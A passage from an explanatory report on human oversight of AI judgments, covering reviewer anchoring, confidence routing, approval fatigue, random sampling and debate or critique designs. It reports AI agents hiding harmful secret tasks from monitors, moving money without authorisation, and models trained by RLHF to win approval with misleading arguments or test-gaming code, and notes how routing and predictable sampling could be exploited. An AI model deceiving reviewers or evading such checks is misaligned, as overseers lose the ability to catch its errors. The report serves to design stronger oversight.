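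When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately picked the right ingredient 8 percent of the time and followed the AI 64 percent of the time. Across the three designs that delayed the advice, people were right 27 percent of the time and followed the AI 48 percent of the time. People without AI were right 49 percent of the time on the same pictures, so delaying the advice prevented less than half of the loss in accuracy.

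The delay did not measurably reduce overall accuracy, which was 57 percent with delayed advice, 56 percent with immediate advice and 42 percent without AI. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three delayed designs, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding before seeing the advice works better than just waiting for it.

Professionals showed a smaller effect. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight recorded their own answers before seeing it. The final answers agreed with the AI on 91 percent of findings in the first group and 89 percent in the second. Most findings were absent, which pushes both figures up. When the AI flagged a finding as present, the first group agreed 71 percent of the time and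 the second 65 percent.

The AI flagged a finding whenever its confidence reached 60 percent. Radiologists who saw the output from the start reported 48 percent of the findings just above that threshold but only 20 percent of those just below it. Among radiologists who made an initial decision before seeing the output, the figures were 40 and 25 percent. A small difference in confidence can't justify such a large jump, so the flag itself must have influenced the radiologists, and it influenced them more when they saw it from the start.

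Deciding before seeing the AI's output also anchors reviewers, to their own first answers. The eight radiologists who decided first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's output, about 5 percent of the answers that conflicted with it. The AI was more accurate than either group, so many of the answers they kept were probably wrong. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 90 percent for those who decided first and 91 percent for the others.

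Deciding first didn't measurably slow the radiologists down, although their speeds varied so much that the experiment could have missed a difference. It also records what reviewers decided before they saw the verdict. The customer-service company could then count how often reviewers drop a correct decision after seeing the AI judge's verdict and how often they fix a wrong one, which it can't do if the verdict is visible from the start.

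### Showing the verdict on request or only on disagreement

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested the other two workflows in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5 percent of the time.

In the first experiment, 80 people judged 160 pairs, half with the AI's verdict on the screen and half with the verdict available on request. They asked for it in 27 percent of the cases where they could. People did best on pairs the AI got wrong when they hadn't asked for the verdict, but they did worse without it on pairs the AI got right. Overall accuracy was similar in the two workflows.

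In a second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict but had to ask to see a score for how similar the two faces were. They asked on 20 percent of pairs when the verdict was wrong and 12 percent when it was right, and they agreed with the AI less often after seeing the score. This suggests that people asked when they already doubted the verdict. A company could log these requests as a weak sign that the verdict is wrong, even if the reviewer accepts it.

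In the third experiment, 86 people judged some pairs alone, some with the verdict visible from the start, and some in the disagreement-only workflow. The table compares the last two conditions with the first decisions people made in the disagreement-only workflow, before they saw any advice. Its figures come from the published percentages.

| Measure | First decision, before any advice | Verdict visible from the start | Verdict only on disagreement |
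|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 74% | 72% | 62% |
| False rejection rate | 10.6% | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Accuracy | 88.3% | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| d′ | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed or selective advice can reduce over-reliance but also leads people to ignore correct advice. People kept a wrong first answer 41 percent of the time when the AI correctly contradicted it, and kept a correct first answer 84 percent of the time when the AI wrongly contradicted it.

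Those percentages leave out cases where the person and the AI made the same mistake, which happened on 26 percent of the pairs the AI got wrong. The verdict never appeared in these cases, so the researchers didn't count them as over-reliance, but for an organisation they are still uncaught errors. When they are included, the disagreement-only workflow had a lower catch rate than showing the verdict from the start. It also had fewer false rejections, and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly. These catch rates come from only nine face pairs the AI got wrong, so another set of pictures could give a different result.

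Showing the AI's verdict only after the reviewer has judged the case has a similar weakness. A reviewer who misses a breach and then sees the AI's "pass" has no reason to look again. Only a second reviewer or a different source of evidence is likely to expose a mistake that both the first reviewer and the AI made.

In the experiment, the first decisions conflicted with the AI's on about 15 percent of pairs, and those pairs included 74 percent of the AI's errors. This suggests that the company could send every disagreement to a second reviewer who sees neither decision, instead of asking the first reviewer to reconsider. The first reviewer would then not be under pressure to give in, but someone would have to judge every case before seeing the verdict. With 10,000 transcripts a week, the company can do that only for a selection.

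### Routing by confidence

Confidence routing is a common way to select cases for review. The organisation accepts verdicts above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to people. This method slightly improved accuracy in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment.

If reviewers don't see high-confidence verdicts, an attacker who learns how to make the AI judge pass a case with high confidence doesn't have to deceive a person, because no reviewer opens the case.

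Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested confidence routing on 1,886 items from nine datasets, including science questions, logic puzzles, long stories and web research. Three of the datasets contained conversations or agent transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving someone. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times and stated its confidence. At least three online workers, from a pool of 420, also answered each item.

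The researchers left out one dataset on which the AI was almost always right. They used 40 percent of the remaining items to set the thresholds and the other 952 to test them. On the test items, the AI was right 68.9 percent of the time, compared with 49.9 percent for a majority vote of the workers. The best routing rule reached 69.3 percent. That gain of 0.4 points, about four items, could easily be due to chance.

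People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of items, so routing items to people could not have improved accuracy much. Sending people exactly those items would have raised accuracy to about 78 percent. The actual rule achieved less than a twentieth of that improvement because confidence was a poor predictor of which items people would get right and the AI would get wrong.

Confidence was least useful on the deception items. Xu and colleagues measured its usefulness with AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance. The best measure of confidence scored 0.81 on 191 items from all the other datasets, but every measure scored about 0.5 on the 306 deception items. Adjusting the threshold or rescaling the scores can't fix this, because the scores contain no information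 about which answers are wrong.

This is some of the most relevant evidence for manipulated judgments. In one of the deception datasets, SHADE-Arena, AI agents tried to complete a harmful secret task, such as leaking information, without alerting an AI monitor. But the agents had not learned to deceive GPT-5-mini in particular, and a stronger model might give more informative scores.

Sending every deception case to people wouldn't have solved the problem either. On SHADE-Arena, the workers' majority vote was right 42 percent of the time and the AI 58 percent. About two thirds of the transcripts were deceptive, so someone who answered "suspicious" every time would have beaten both. The workers tended to recognise familiar kinds of fraud, while the AI tended to notice small departures from the instructions, such as a wrong payment amount. This suggests routing cases by type instead of by confidence,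 but the researchers found the pattern after looking at the results.

The company can also select cases using signals that an agent's typed text cannot influence. For example, ordinary software could flag every transcript whose action log shows an account change before the identity check was complete. Anthropic applies a similar idea to its coding agent, Claude Code. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the AI that checks the agent's actions sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's commentary, which might lead it to a wrong decision. In an early test, this check still missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

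### Help with the least certain cases

Xu and colleagues also tested two ways to help people with the items on which the AI was least confident. Both tests used 122 items.

In one study, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the AI's 37.7 percent. Most of the improvement came from items where the AI's main answer was right. People's accuracy on those items rose from 43.5 to 60.9 percent. When the AI's main answer was wrong, their accuracy rose only from 19.3 to 24.6 percent, which could be due to chance, and they adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61 percent of the time. They also tended to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was right.

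Showing people two suggestions from the same model did little to help them catch the AI's errors. Sekwenz and colleagues got a more encouraging result in their experiment with competing legal provisions, where people could choose from a complete list. Two suggestions can both be wrong, and showing one first may work much like recommending it.

The other method split each item into smaller questions. The AI answered the ones it was confident about, people answered the rest, and the AI combined the answers. This raised accuracy from 37.5 to 62.5 percent on long stories and from 45 to 55 percent on web research, but lowered it from 50 to 8 percent on graduate-level science questions.

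The method failed on all 17 deception items because the AI broke the topic of the conversation into smaller questions, instead of breaking down the question about deception. When an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click a malicious link, GPT-5-mini produced ten questions about gardening, the subject of the lesson, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. When an agent moved money to an unauthorised account, GPT-5-mini asked 14 questions about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered them all with high confidence and sent none to a person.

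The company could make the same mistake if it let the judge choose the questions for reviewers. For the failed-payment transcript, questions such as "Was the payment plan affordable?" would never lead reviewers to notice the early disclosure of the balance. Each question should come from a rule in the written policy, and the reviewer should be able to see the transcript around the relevant lines.

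### Rare errors are easier to miss

Even when a wrong verdict reaches a reviewer, it may be one of very few. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Someone searching X-rays of luggage for weapons is more likely to miss one if almost every bag is harmless. This can happen because people stop searching sooner and because they become less willing to report something doubtful.

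Signal detection theory shows how large the second effect could be. At the company, where one verdict in a hundred is wrong, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who makes as few mistakes as possible catches about 10 percent of the wrong ones. The same reviewer would catch 46 percent if a tenth of all verdicts were wrong, and 84 percent if half were. Real reviewers may adjust less, but a low catch rate can be a sensible response to a queue in which nearly everything is right, rather than a sign of laziness or lack of skill.

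The Swedish mammography experiment by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues fits this account. Half of the women had cancer, and radiologists working without AI recalled about a third of the healthy ones. No screening programme could recall healthy women at that rate, so the radiologists were probably much quicker to suspect cancer than they would be in routine screening. But the mammograms may also have been unusually difficult.

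In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of frequency directly by changing how many of the face pairs showed different people. This biased participants' responses but didn't affect their overall performance, as one would expect if their decision threshold had shifted but their ability hadn't. The study varied how common mismatched faces were, not how often the AI was wrong, so it is only indirect evidence about reviewers of AI verdicts.

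In another experiment in the same study, 94 people used the same AI, described in different ways. They followed it more when they believed it was highly accurate, but their performance improved most when they had no accuracy figure. Telling the company's reviewers that the judge is right 99 percent of the time may therefore make them less likely to catch its mistakes.

### Volume and repeated approval

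Coding agents, which write and run software, provide current evidence on what happens when people approve one AI request after another. Many of these agents ask permission before they run a command. Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic figure was 93 percent.

Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

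The decline fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as requests pile up. But testers who received many requests may also have differed from the rest, such as by working faster. The testers had no real projects to protect, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also using the results to promote an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

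Fatigue may not fully explain the low catch rate. If the testers refused safe commands about 3 percent of the time, the rate at which ordinary users refuse requests, their d′ was only about 0.8. That would mean they were bad at recognising danger as well as reluctant to refuse. This estimate is rough because it combines data from two groups of people.

Part of the difficulty may come from what the screen shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A command to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but the script can contain anything. Such a request resembles a verdict-only display, and reading it more carefully wouldn't reveal the danger.

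People are more critical when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of its individual requests. Plans are probably easier to find fault with, but they also interrupt people less often and show what the agent intends to do.

The company should interpret a rising acceptance rate carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, argues that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than growing trust. People can also change how they supervise. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites data showing that experienced Claude Code users auto-approve actions more often but also interrupt the agent more often.

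Reviewing fewer cases carefully can catch more errors than clicking through many. Suppose 1 percent of verdicts are wrong. A reviewer who checks 300 full transcripts and catches 74 percent of errors, the rate for full articles in Irons and colleagues' experiment, will find about 2.2 wrong verdicts on average. A reviewer who clicks through 1,000 verdicts and catches 13.6 percent of errors, the testers' rate, will find about 1.4. The two rates come from different tasks, but the comparison shows why the number of completed reviews is a poor measure of oversight.

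### A random sample of confident verdicts

To find manipulation that confidence routing hides, the company also needs to review a random sample of the verdicts it would otherwise accept.

Suppose someone has manipulated 1 percent of the confident verdicts. Each verdict in the sample then has a 99 percent chance of being unaffected, and the chance that a sample of 300 contains at least one manipulated verdict is

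1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The reviewer also has to notice it. If the catch rate is h, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.01h)^300. The table applies this formula to four catch rates.

| Catch rate | Chance of finding at least one in 300 | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 299 |
| 74% (full article, Irons and colleagues) | 89% | 404 |
| 41% (explanation, Irons and colleagues) | 71% | 730 |
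| 13.6% (Claude Code testers) | 34% | 2,202 |

At five minutes per transcript, 404 full checks would take about 34 hours. These figures are optimistic for an attack, because the catch rates come from experiments where nobody had designed the material to fool a reviewer.

As with summaries, random sampling is poor at finding rare manipulation. If manipulation affects only one confident verdict in a thousand, even a perfect reviewer would need to check about 3,000 confident verdicts for a 95 percent chance of finding a manipulated one. The company should also investigate customer complaints and mismatches in the logs.

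The sample has to be actually random. Ordinary software should draw it after the judge has finished, and every confident verdict should have a chance of being selected. If the judge picks the sample, or an agent can predict which transcripts people will read, the agent can manipulate the others.

The company should also mix the sample with the low-confidence cases and hide from reviewers why it chose each one. Reviewers who know they are checking confident passes will expect to find almost no errors. Suppose the week's queue has 300 confident verdicts, 3 of them wrong, and 200 low-confidence verdicts, 80 of them wrong. About 17 percent of the mixed queue is wrong, compared with 1 percent of the confident verdicts. The higher error rate gives reviewers more reason to stay alert, provided nothing else on the screen reveals which group a case came from.

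## What the human judge sees in scalable oversight designs

The customer-service company's reviewers could judge any transcript by reading it, given enough time. Other AI outputs are harder to check because a reviewer may lack the expertise to judge a legal argument or a long program, or may face more text than anyone could read. Scalable oversight is the study of methods that use AI to help people supervise systems whose work they couldn't judge unaided. So far it has mainly been aimed at training, in which developers reward a model when a person or another model approves its output. A reviewer who approves wrong answers therefore trains the model to produce more of them.

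Choosing a scalable oversight method also means choosing what to show the person who decides. Researchers usually call this person the judge, but the job is the same as a reviewer's.

### A list of flaws beside the output

In the simplest design, critique, the reviewer sees an output and an AI's list of its possible flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries of one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. The reviewers could open the passage but were told to read only as much as they needed. Some also saw up to eight critiques from an AI model, sorted by how helpful the model predicted each would be.

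People wrote one set of summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw, which makes this one of the few experiments on deliberate manipulation. The AI's critiques raised the share of hidden flaws that reviewers found from 27 percent to 45 percent, which is still less than half. The share of reviewers' criticisms that were valid hardly changed (71 percent with help and 73 percent without), so they weren't just criticizing more freely. The writers were trying to mislead human readers, so the result doesn't show what happens when someone also tries to fool the AI critic.

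OpenAI later tested the same idea on code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model that attaches comments to quoted lines of a program. Paid reviewers with a median of five years' Python experience saw the whole program and could run it and look things up. For some, the review form opened with CriticGPT's comments already in it.

Reviewers who saw CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive reviews than reviewers who didn't. They also reported fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT alone, but more than unaided reviewers. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own, which suggests that people are better at filtering an AI's list than at noticing what is missing from it.

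A critic can also find problems in work people have already approved. McAleese and colleagues ran a critic on ChatGPT answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, second reviewers who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24 percent of cases. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to 6 percent of "flawless" answers. Part of that gap comes from selection, since the 24 percent covers only answers the critic had flagged.

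In the failed-payment case, a useful critique would read, "Line 4 gives the balance before the identity check in lines 7 and 8." A reviewer could confirm that in seconds. An empty list is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the transcript is clean, that the critic missed the breach, or that the critic followed an instruction in the chat to report nothing. Saunders and colleagues found signs that models have relevant knowledge about flaws that they leave out of their critiques, which is another reason not to treat an empty list as grounds for skipping the transcript.

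### Two arguments and the quotations behind them

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AIs defend opposite answers, and the reviewer picks a winner. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one. Si and colleagues' pairs of opposing explanations were a one-turn debate.

Many early experiments used questions about long stories. In the best-known design, the debaters could read the story, but the reviewer saw only the passages they chose to quote. This let researchers imitate the knowledge gap between an expert AI and an ordinary person.

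Such a reviewer needs some protection against invented quotations. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll publish prompts that show how this works. When an AI finishes its argument, software searches the story for each quotation and marks it as verified if the words match exactly. Otherwise the software marks it as unverified, and the instructions tell the judge not to trust it.

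A verified quotation shows only that the words appear in the text, not who said them, what came before them or what the debater left out. In the failed-payment case, a debater arguing for "pass" could accurately quote only lines 7 and 8. The reviewer would learn about line 4 only if the opponent quoted it, and would also need line numbers to see that the disclosure came first.

Early experiments on debate had mixed results, which Carro, Mester and colleagues review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues reported two experiments in which short debates did not improve accuracy. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger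 models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains part of the 2023 result. Reviewers with a single adviser made many of their errors because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate can quote. But a 2024 study found that debate gave judges no consistent advantage over answering directly when they could see everything the debaters could. Much of debate's benefit may therefore come from showing reviewers evidence they couldn't otherwise see, so a company that can open the transcript should expect less benefit from it.

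### People judging debates in 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments have tested debate on people who already hold an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views and half were sceptical. Each person gave a first answer, then read three rounds of argument from either two GPT-4o debaters or a single GPT-4o adviser. The AIs cited reference sources, and participants could question them between rounds.

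Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent. With a single adviser, their accuracy fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. The adviser argued for a randomly chosen side, which was wrong in 230 of the 448 sessions. In those 230 sessions, judges were right 61 percent of the time before hearing the adviser and 37 percent afterwards, according to the published counts.

If we treat the adviser's position as a verdict, these reviewers caught 37 percent of wrong verdicts and rejected 16 percent of right ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.7 and a c of about 0.7. In a debate, neither side is labelled "the AI's verdict", so an accuracy of 70 percent corresponds to catching about 70 percent of wrong verdicts and rejecting about 30 percent of right ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.05 and a c of about 0. On these rough figures, debate made people better at telling right from wrong (higher d′)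 and less inclined to defer (lower c).

The comparison flatters debate in one respect, because few organisations would use an adviser that is wrong half the time. Let p be the share of cases in which the adviser is right. If people kept responding as they did in this experiment, their accuracy with the adviser would be

0.84p + 0.37(1 − p)

This exceeds debate's 70 percent when p is above about 0.7, and the customer-service company's AI judge is far above that level. At the rates above, a human judge using debate would catch 70 of the AI judge's 100 wrong verdicts each week but overturn about 2,960 right ones. Debate, like competing labels, makes more sense where the AI judge is often wrong.

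Carro and colleagues used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and scientific topics that few people know about. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and reviewers saw no source text. Reviewers' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate. It went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent after a single adviser, a change that could be due to chance. The debate group had more room to improve because it started lower.

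Combining several reviewers' answers improved accuracy, which reached 65.3 percent when Carro and colleagues weighted the votes by confidence. Letting reviewers discuss the debate with each other brought no measurable improvement. AI models acting as reviewers gained less from debate than people did. Debate improved the answers of some models, left most unchanged and made a few worse, so a company can't assume that a cheap model could replace human reviewers.

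Presentation can also sway the judge's verdict. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people decide which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story they hadn't read. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments in a style meant to exploit a known bias. On average, this moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. They used only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI model, so everyday differences in style may matter less.

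Only 30 percent of participants identified which side had the altered style. Speaking order mattered even more. People were right 63 percent of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. A review screen should therefore randomize the order, and two people reviewing the same case should see different orders.

People who focused on physical evidence when explaining their decisions were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. They may simply have been more careful readers. Even so, it would take little effort to ask each reviewer to name the line of source material that settles the case.

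### Summaries of summaries

A debate fits on one screen only if the dispute is short enough. Recursive summarisation is designed for material that is too long to read. An AI splits a text into sections, summarises each one, then summarises groups of those summaries until a single summary covers the whole text. Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied this method to whole books in 2021.

The method keeps each reviewer's task manageable because nobody has to read the whole book. At the lowest level, the reviewer compares a summary with a few pages of text. At higher levels, the reviewer compares a summary with the summaries it was made from, and sees the original text only if the software lets them open the levels below.

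When summaries are built from other summaries, a detail omitted near the bottom is missing from every later check. If each level keeps an important detail 90 percent of the time, the chance that it survives three levels is 0.9³, or about 73 percent. A reviewer at the top could correctly conclude that the final summary matches the summaries beneath it, even though they all omit a breach described in the source.

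If the company summarised each agent's calls by day, week and month, a manager reading the monthly summary would face this problem. The manager would need access to every level down to the transcripts. Following a few randomly chosen transcripts up through the summaries would also show where details disappear. Auditors call this tracing, whereas checking the monthly summary against the weekly ones is only vouching.

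### What each design can leave hidden

The table compares the designs as displays. "Selects" means that the AI decides which facts the reviewer sees without further searching.

| Design | What the reviewer sees | Access to the source material | Who selects | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique (Saunders and colleagues, McAleese and colleagues) | The output and a list of possible flaws | Yes: the passage, or code that the reviewer can run | The AI critic | A flaw missing from the list, if the reviewer relies on the list |
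| Single adviser (Michael and colleagues) | One argument and answers to questions | Quotations only | The adviser | Evidence against the adviser's answer |
| Debate with verified quotations (Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues) | Two arguments, with exact quotations marked | Quotations only | Both debaters | Anything that neither debater quotes, and the context of what they do quote |
| Debate without a source text (Carro and colleagues) | Two arguments | None | Both debaters | An invented fact that the opponent doesn't challenge |
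| Recursive summarisation (Wu and colleagues) | A summary and the summaries it came from | At the lowest level | The AI that wrote the lower summaries | Anything omitted at a lower level |

Of these designs, only critique normally lets the reviewer search the whole source. An experiment with open web access shows that adding this freedom to the other designs may not be enough.

### When people search for evidence and still defer

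In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could check an AI's answers to questions outside their expertise. The questions had two options each and covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language.

In a preliminary experiment, 192 people could chat with GPT-3.5 before answering. They were right 69 percent of the time, significantly less often than the AI alone, which was right 75 percent of the time. Another group also saw short AI-written arguments for both options. They were right 73 percent of the time, which did not differ significantly from the AI alone.

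The main experiment gave people much more opportunity to check. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they first estimated the probability that each option was right. They then saw an answer and argument from GPT-4, with a warning that its answers were usually but not always correct. They updated their estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes without generative AI, and gave a final estimate.

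About half the participants also received six research questions from GPT-4, meant to help them check its answer. The questions did not improve accuracy, which was 73 percent for people who received them, 74 percent for people who did not, and 75 percent for GPT-4 alone. In the first of two waves of participants, those who received the questions did significantly worse, but the second wave showed no such difference.

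More worryingly, when GPT-4 was wrong, both groups tended to be more confident in its answers after their research than before. Their confidence rose more when GPT-4 was right, so they were somewhat sensitive to the truth.

Participants' explanations suggest how this happened. One participant who had accepted a wrong answer about hearsay evidence wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Recchia and colleagues describe this as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. People looked for something that contradicted the AI, didn't find it, and counted that as support.

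Finding no contradiction is stronger evidence for an answer when the research was more likely to expose an error. If research exposes a wrong answer with probability f and never seems to contradict a right one, finding no contradiction multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 1/(1 − f). GPT-4's answers were right 75 percent of the time, so the odds start at 3 to 1. They rise to 15 to 1, a 94 percent chance, if research exposes 80 percent of errors, but only to 3.75 to 1, a 79 percent chance, if it exposes 20 percent.

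For these participants, f was probably low. Experts who looked at the wrong answers judged that only 39 percent of GPT-4's research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. The figure was 55 percent even among the questions GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Many of them would also have taken a long time to research properly.

This experiment shows more clearly than the others on human reviewers that access to sources can fail to protect people, because its participants had time to search and were explicitly told to. But no group did the research without first seeing GPT-4's answer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that answer from the difficulty of the questions. Recchia and colleagues also say that experts, or people using stronger methods such as debate over several turns, might do better.

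The company's task is easier because the transcript contains the relevant lines and the reviewer knows the policy. Even so, a reviewer who opens a "pass" and looks for confirmation will find the identity check. To make a search that finds nothing informative, the screen should require the reviewer to enter something specific, such as the number of the first line that reveals anything about the account. A reviewer who has to enter a line number can't mistake a vague impression for a completed check.

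### Answering when you know and deferring when you don't

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an encouraging early result in scalable oversight. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic had found that people who chatted with an AI answered difficult questions better than people or the AI did alone. The researchers thought people succeeded partly by questioning the AI closely.

Recchia and colleagues found a different pattern in the conversations about MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They were most accurate when they sent none. One would expect this if people answered the questions they already knew and accepted the AI's answer to the rest.

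Such a strategy can beat both partners without anyone catching an AI error by examining its answer. If a person knows the answer to a share k of the questions, and the AI is right on a share a of the others, their combined accuracy is

k + (1 − k)a

Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 percent of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest, scoring 55 percent alone. An AI is right on 65 percent of the questions, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the questions they know and accepts the AI's answer on the others, the pair scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.65, or 79 percent. The pair does better than either alone, even though the person never checks the AI's work on the 60 percent of questions where they need to judge it. If the AI also knew every answer the person knows, the pair would score no higher than the AI alone.

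Hard questions may simply have led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that people used this strategy. Recchia and colleagues say only that the strategy may explain some of the gain. They found no such pattern in a second task, where people could not already have known the answers. That task used questions about long stories that participants had no time to read in full.

A reviewer and an AI judge can score better together than either does alone, even if the reviewer can't assess any unfamiliar verdict. An organisation should therefore calculate the catch rate separately for cases that its reviewers could not have decided from prior knowledge.

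### Training against what the reviewer can't see

People's responses had no effect on the AI's errors in any of these experiments, but they do in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, build a second model that predicts those ratings, and train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. If reviewers approve wrong answers that look right, the model can get a higher score by making its wrong answers more convincing.

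A display that leaves out information therefore becomes more dangerous when reviewers' verdicts feed into training. If the company trained a chatbot on approvals from reviewers who couldn't see the action log, the chatbot could change an account without permission, deny it, and lose no reward.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judged a model's outputs before and after RLHF. For a reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to review a question, two possible answers, the model's choice with its argument, and the full passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words, which most people need about 15 minutes to read, so the evaluators didn't have time to use all the material they were shown.

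For a programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct. They could write their own tests and run the program. Wen and colleagues report how often people accepted wrong outputs, and the catch rates in the table are calculated from those figures.

| Task and training signal | Catch rate before training | Catch rate after training |
|---|---|---|
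| Reading, signal based on judgments of similar arguments | 59% | 35% |
| Reading, signal based on general user preferences | 53% | 30% |
| Programming, signal based on two simple tests | 70% | 52% |

After training, the models were barely better at the tasks, but human evaluators approved their outputs more often. The evaluators put in no less effort. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

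The trained reading model argued for wrong answers more consistently and chose or invented more convincing evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators thought to write, so those tests became a poor way to find the code's faults. One program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 percent of the full set.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how far this applies to ordinary training. They found that in the reading task, the model that supplied the training signal had no access to the story, so it could reward a persuasive argument but had little basis for rewarding a correct one. The model in training was given only the start of each story, which in about 86 to 88 percent of cases did not contain enough information to settle the question.

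When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full text and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent and the original pattern disappeared. They tested only one of the three training set-ups and did not repeat the study with people. When they kept the newer model but cut the text again, the model learned little, but its accuracy did not fall as its reward rose. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result.

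Wen and colleagues reply in *Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from one of the reward models to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text, and that shortening the text is common in widely used training software. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentioned these choices.

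The dispute weakens the claim that standard RLHF commonly produces models that mislead people. But the measured fall in human catch rates remains, and Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if the faults they found explained most of the effect in programming. They also accept that optimising for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. Even on their account, the reading experiment is a reason to be careful about what a display leaves out, because a training signal produced without access to the source can't reward faithfulness to it.

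An organisation that trains on reviewers' verdicts should check a separate sample using more information than reviewers usually see, and keep those verdicts out of training. If approval rises in the usual reviews but not in the sample, the system may have learned to win approval based on the limited information reviewers usually see.

### When competition brings hidden evidence forward

Supporters of debate have a good reply to many of these problems. An opponent benefits from revealing inconvenient evidence that a single adviser would benefit from hiding. In the failed-payment case, the AI arguing for "fail" wins by quoting line 4. The reviewer doesn't need to search the whole conversation, because that AI has a reason to do it.

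*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) summarises the formal version of this argument, which comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Suppose a person can solve only problems in the class P, where the number of steps needed grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. With a debate whose number of rounds also grows at a manageable rate, that person can certify answers to any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes P and that most researchers believe is much larger.

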